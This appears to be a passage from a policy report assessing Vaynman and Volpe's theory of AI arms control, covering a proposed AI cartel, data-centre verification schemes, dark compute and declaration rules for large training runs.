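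AI may also remove visible features that mark a machine as military. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters or life support. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a navy secretly fitting missile launchers to a civilian cargo vessel with AI navigation, producing a crewless warship that looks like any other freighter. But much of the deception comes from hiding the launchers, which a navy could also do on a freighter with a crew. Their example of cruise missiles is perhaps more useful. These have long been easy to tell from civilian aircraft, but some now choose targets, fly in coordinated groups and plan routes around defences, drawing on advances in autonomy also found in small commercial drones.

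Governments can push in the other direction. The visible difference between Soviet missiles and space launchers in the 1970s came partly from decisions that had nothing to do with arms control, since the military wanted silos that could survive an attack and the space programme wanted to lift heavier loads. Vaynman and Volpe suggest creating similar differences in AI on purpose, while the technology is still young:

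- **Watermarks.** Military AI would carry a verifiable digital marker that civilian AI would not need.
- **Separate hardware.** Armed forces would run their AI on specialised chips or other distinctive equipment.
- **Isolated networks.** Developers of military AI would work on systems with no connection to civilian networks.
- **Explainable decisions.** Military AI would have to produce reasoning that people could follow and audit, while civilian models could remain opaque.

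If only military systems must carry the watermark, a government can cheat by leaving it off. Finding an unmarked model would not prove cheating by itself, because civilian models can be unmarked too. Inspectors would have to find an unmarked model inside a weapon, so they would need access to weapons.

Recent American policy also conflicts with keeping military hardware separate from civilian hardware. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense signed a memorandum on making the armed forces "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes its demand for systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes publicly released AI models as the foundation of Pentagon systems. A military that wants the newest commercial model as soon as it appears has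 a strong reason to keep its equipment compatible with civilian equipment, and Vaynman and Volpe's measures would somewhat slow its adoption of new models.

### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the leading powers would still gain from keeping military AI recognisable. Weapons that rivals can see can deter them, and nobody has to guess what military work is hidden in a civilian project. Keeping weapons visible also lets the powers limit particular ones later if they become too dangerous or expensive.

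Vaynman and Volpe do not think a single dominant state could impose the necessary rules. They argue that AI development is spread too widely and lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. As evidence, they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which kept producing competitive models despite US restrictions on advanced chips. This shows that the restrictions had limits, but not that AI has no choke points, because advanced chips do come from specialised factories.

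They also reject a pact between the United States and China, because other governments, including the European Union's members, have significant capabilities and because private companies may matter as much as states. The point about companies has held up better. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls AI a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) also notes that people often present the race as one between two countries, although it suggests that defence spending and the pursuit of technological independence may soon change this. For now the two governments deal with each other directly. AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence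 Around AI and Stability?*

Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel", a coalition of leading states and companies that would set common standards for putting AI into weapons. Members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everyone else. An outside country would have to adopt the cartel's standards to receive military AI or security guarantees from a member. Similarly, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group require safeguards on the civilian nuclear technology they export. Inside the cartel, members would audit military AI systems and monitor the places where developers build them. Vaynman and Volpe offer these rules as preliminary examples and leave the details to a longer study.

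Companies would also have to agree. Vaynman and Volpe find that firms have joined restrictive schemes because buyers pay more for approved goods, because governments shut outsiders out of a market, or because governments provide help that makes compliance cheaper. Fear of exclusion led the American chemical industry, for example, to support joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, since staying out could have cost it up to $600 million a year in lost business. AI companies might have a similar motive, since governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from firms outside the scheme.

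The comparison omits the 2023 article's point that chemical companies had few valuable secrets left to protect. Today's AI companies look more like the biotechnology firms that fought inspections. The prospect of military contracts might persuade them to attach a watermark, but the contracts would have to be worth much more to persuade them to let a competitor's government watch their developers at work.

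### Cheating and disclosure

The proposed audits seem to have the same problem that led Vaynman and Volpe to reject an IAEA for AI. If China cannot let American inspectors examine its AI because they might learn its military secrets, it is hard to see why it would let a cartel that includes the United States audit its military AI. Checking for a watermark may require less access than checking what a model can do, but monitoring developers could require a lot of it.

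The authors address the incentive to cheat in a long footnote. An agreement can work, they write, only if no leader could keep a secret advantage for long and if the advantage from cheating would be small. They then apply this to AI, and three things have to be true:

- The first state to build AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries.
- A state must not gain a large or lasting military advantage by disguising weapons that used to be easy to recognise.
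- The rules must not reveal private corporate information that would weaken the participants' strategic positions or make them vulnerable.

If these assumptions changed significantly, they add, nobody might agree to cooperate at all.

The condition about corporate information assumes that members have already found a way to verify the rules without revealing too much. Without such a method, the cartel faces the same disclosure problem as a treaty. But a method that worked for the cartel might also help to verify other limits on AI, which would make the dead zone less of an obstacle than the first half of the chapter suggests. Vaynman and Volpe do not resolve this tension.

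Volpe's other comments also raise doubts about how much states want their weapons to be recognisable. In his NPS Foundation interview, he describes space and cyber capabilities, in which he includes AI, as "shrouded in secrecy and disguised behind peaceful auspices". For its claim that technologies in the dead zone push states towards competition, the chapter cites "Duplicity and Disclosure", a working paper that he and Vaynman took to a Stanford workshop in June 2024. In February 2025, Volpe wrote on Bluesky that the two had presented new research on how technology shapes the way states arm. The chapter is the latest work on AI in IFSH's publication list, though his profile there lists "alternative governance options" for AI arms races as a current interest.

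### The assumptions in late 2026

Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2025 that AGI could emerge within five to ten years. Other forecasts are shorter. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in the same RAND collection, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Segal writes that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably as developers scale them up, which he says is not a given. Vaynman and Volpe say their argument does not depend strongly on the date. An early arrival would mainly reduce the time available to set up a cartel, which they already expected to be short.

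Secrecy is a bigger problem for the argument. Vaynman and Volpe assumed that rivals would reach major milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs would be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their progress. They cite, for example, Anthropic's 2024 announcement that it had deployed its Claude model on a Top Secret government system to help assess nuclear risks. But Segal notes that people inside the leading laboratories hold most of the knowledge about new models' strengths and weaknesses, and Singh argues that nobody outside them can measure who is winning.

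Companies still have reasons to announce a breakthrough, so the assumption still partly holds. But a government can know that a rival has a stronger model without knowing how much stronger it is or how long the lead will last. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe make cooperation depend on secret leads being short, and governments that rely on the companies for this information will find it difficult to judge whether they are.

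The size of a first mover's advantage is also in dispute. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an AI race that could produce a lasting monopoly may offer no basis for restraint. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear-armed rival in a single strike. If he is right, no state would gain the most dangerous kind of advantage. But in the same volume, RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that thinks the winner will take everything would have reason to cheat even if Fearon is right.

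*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" pledge that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Like the proposed cartel, it brings a government and leading companies into one arrangement. But signing it required little of the companies, so their signatures are almost no evidence of whether they would accept the audits that a cartel would require.

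## How have other writers applied the theory, and does it rule out verifying AI agreements?

Vaynman and Volpe assess AI as a single technology. Several writers who use their framework divide AI into parts, some of which look easier to monitor than AI as a whole.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) follows a foundation model from its inputs to its use in the field. Alan Hickey, who was working at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, argues that integration matters mostly once a model is in use, while distinguishability varies from stage to stage. He rates algorithms very low on distinguishability, since companies keep the details secret and a trained model fits into files small enough to copy unnoticed. He also rates data low, because developers can adapt a civilian model to military work by fine-tuning it, a short extra round of training on specialised material that costs far less than the original.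 He rates computing power slightly higher, because large concentrations of chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

Hickey gives military hardware a high rating. A missile defence system such as the American Aegis can stop only some kinds of missile, so rivals can judge whom it threatens. A general AI model might learn to track missiles of every range, but the interceptors would still have to be rebuilt to hit them. He concludes that limits on weapons are more practical than limits on models, much as Vaynman and Volpe did a year later. But he warns that although inspectors can count missiles, they can't easily confirm which model a weapon is running, because its owner can change the software after they leave.

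In his paper, Hickey described military use of foundation models as very limited, and he expected armed forces to run them on older, sturdier chips. The Pentagon's 2026 push to adopt new commercial models quickly makes his description out of date and his prediction less likely.

James Fearon applies the theory more narrowly. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects AGI to do more to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons than to help one great power defeat another. The United States and China would both want to prevent this, but Fearon doubts that they could do so easily, because wide scientific access to the technology would bring enormous benefits and prohibited work would be hard to monitor. He cites Volpe, who places biotechnology in the dead zone. That citation supports only the biological half of his concern, since governments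 have accepted inspectors for chemical weapons. Even if nobody could monitor the AI that designed a chemical weapon, inspectors could still visit plants that could make it, and Fearon notes that industrial production is easier to detect.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from the same two properties. They agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from most civilian AI work, because it would need the largest data centres, and that the economy could not yet depend on a system nobody had built. A treaty against such projects would then fall in the permissive zone. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could change if developers learn to split training between sites or to do it with far less computing. Their second point also has a problem, because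 the data centres that would train a superintelligence already exist and may already be doing commercial and military work.

Katzke and Futerman add that verification need not be very good, because each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning a dangerous race. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same. If the reward for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to exceed one in two, and if the reward were above 10, racing would always be the better choice. So their argument for light verification, like the AI cartel, depends on cheating bringing no large advantage.

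### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, is less confident that better technology will make an agreement easier. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he places a large training cluster somewhere between two of Vaynman and Volpe's examples, missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, the cluster is a large fixed installation that outsiders can find. But the same chips can serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme, just as a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

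Suppose China agreed to give monitors summary reports of how its companies use their chips. Over time, the reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and gaps in them might show how reliable its equipment is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchasing records to estimate when the laboratory's next model was due. AI makes this analysis easier, and the rival can store the data until it has better AI.

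China would therefore have a reason to provide less access. The United States would then be less certain that China was complying, and American opponents of the agreement could use the uncertainty to demand more access, which would increase China's fear of espionage. Daley calls this a feedback loop. It can make an agreement harder to reach even as the monitoring technology improves.

His historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept rather than on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

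Daley proposes slowing the loop with a requirement he calls "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. This extends Vaynman's idea that inspectors should be able to demonstrate control over the information they gather. Vaynman and Volpe treat disclosure risk mainly as a consequence of how widely a technology is used, but filterability is a feature of the inspection, so negotiators could in principle reduce the risk without changing the technology. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he regards success against a hostile state as conjecture. Filtering also would not restrict what a rival learns through its own spies and satellites.

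AI may also weaken the monitoring of older weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model a race between technologies that help states hide a nuclear programme and technologies that help others detect it. They give hiding an illustrative starting score of 20 and detection 50, so detection begins with the advantage. They expect commercial AI to make hiding easier quickly and smoothly, while governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. They cite Volpe's 2019 article on the danger that 3D printing could help states evade trade controls. His other scenario, in which networked printers leave records for inspectors, would instead improve detection.

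### How to check a data centre without exposing its contents

Filterability is close to what engineers working on AI verification are trying to build. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, describe how one state could prove that its computing followed agreed rules without showing a rival its models or data. In outline, the check has four steps:

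1. Equipment in the inspected data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of work. This is a short string calculated from the code, data and model. It does not reveal them, but it would no longer match if someone later substituted different files.
2. The two states build and guard a separate, neutral data centre, designed so that neither can read the other's information there.
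3. The inspected state sends its encrypted files to the neutral site, where a computer confirms that they match the earlier string.
4. The other state's tests run on the files, and only the result leaves the building, such as a finding that a training run stayed below a limit.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have. But both states would have to trust the chips, and no one can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Monitors could instead attach devices to the network that connects the chips. These devices could be much simpler than the chips, so two rivals might manufacture them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take only months to design and install once serious work began, though they leave open how difficult and costly a large system would be.

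They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues agree that verification could eventually work and explain more fully how it might fail. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely separate layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. If a government defeated one layer, another might still expose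 it.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances. For example, if monitors rerun part of a training job to check that it produces the declared model, a cheating state might design code and data to pass that test. Engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and nobody has built the trusted computing clusters that would analyse the results. The two reports are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage is an author of both.

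This research weakens Vaynman and Volpe's case against inspecting AI, which rests on the idea that inspectors would probably have to see a model's algorithms and training data. In the Oxford design, a computer examines these and the inspectors see only an answer. But no state has yet trusted such a system with its secrets, so the designs show a possible way around the disclosure constraint, but not that governments would use it.

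### Rules on AI inside weapons

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about detailed rules on AI in weapons. They rate verification of these rules as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort, because weapons move around and armed forces do not want a rival to know where they are or what they can do. The AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe prefer would have to audit AI in weapons, since its purpose is to keep military AI recognisable. It therefore needs the checks that Harack and colleagues expect to be hardest, while the arms control that Vaynman and Volpe reject includes rules on data centres, which Harack and colleagues think states could learn to verify.

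Hickey's high rating for military hardware is compatible with this because he is rating something different. Outsiders can often see that an armed drone is military, but not how its software chooses a target. A limit on the number of drones of a certain type would be much easier to verify than a rule about when their software may fire.

### A rule that developers must declare every large training run

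The theory also leads to a different conclusion if an agreement applies to AI systems regardless of their purpose. Daley considers a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Both countries could keep building larger models, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

Daley does not grade this rule on Vaynman and Volpe's six attributes. The grades below are this report's inferences from Vaynman and Volpe's definitions.

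| Attribute | Telling military AI from civilian AI | Telling a large training run from other computing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Poor: both can use the same chips and buildings | Fair: size and power use show a site's capacity, but not what it is computing |
| Development pathways | Poor: both can use much the same data and methods | Fair: a large run occupies many chips for a long time, but so can other work |
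| Deployment patterns | Mixed: weapons are visible, office software is not | Of little use: the rule applies before anyone deploys the model |
| Conversion speed | Poor: fine-tuning is quick and cheap | Poor: operators can switch chips from serving users to training |
| Range of uses | Very broad | Very broad |
| Marginal cost | Low: copying a model costs very little | High: each large run is expensive, so there are few to check |

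On these grades the rule does better than a ban on military AI, but it remains in the dead zone, near its border with the disclosure constraint, where prospects are somewhat better. The parties also do not have to distinguish civilian from military use, unless they exempt military runs. This is a considerable advantage, because Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that external signs alone are unlikely to show which kind of work a data centre is doing. A rival would learn from a declaration that a large model was coming, but not what it was for.

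A government could still try to evade the rule with a hidden cluster. To detect one, monitors could count the chips a country has and check how much of the chips' time was spent on declared work. Brundage calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute". The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had two million AI chips and monitors could account for 99 per cent of them, 20,000 would be missing, and Baker and colleagues treat the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale. A higher threshold would tolerate a larger error but would leave more models outside the rule. Secret chip production would make the count unreliable whatever the threshold.

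A developer might also split a large run into many small jobs. Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of small jobs, which should work well if inspectors can recognise the pieces. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors check 1 per cent of all jobs at random. If they recognise every piece they examine, the chance of missing the whole run is about 1 in 23,000. If they recognise only one piece in ten, the chance rises to more than one in three. Random checking therefore depends less on the number of checks than on whether a small job shows signs of belonging to a larger run. It would also miss any jobs run on hidden chips.

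More efficient training is harder to deal with because it breaks no rule. If developers halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, after three years they could reach it with an eighth of the original amount. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by using more computing when they answer, without a new training run. The missile export rules of 1987 had a similar problem once smaller drones dominated the market. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover cheaper and more numerous runs by more organisations. Inspectors would need to see more of the ordinary economy, and the rule would move back towards the dead zone.

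Even a narrow check could reveal a lot. Daley expects that monitors might learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Governments could do this for new buildings, which would limit what inspectors learned when they visited a commercial site. But a rule that covers training regardless of its purpose would also apply at the military sites, so armed forces would have to accept monitoring there or ask for an exemption. With an exemption, the parties would again have to decide which runs were military, and a government could use that label to hide the runs its rival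 most wanted to know about.
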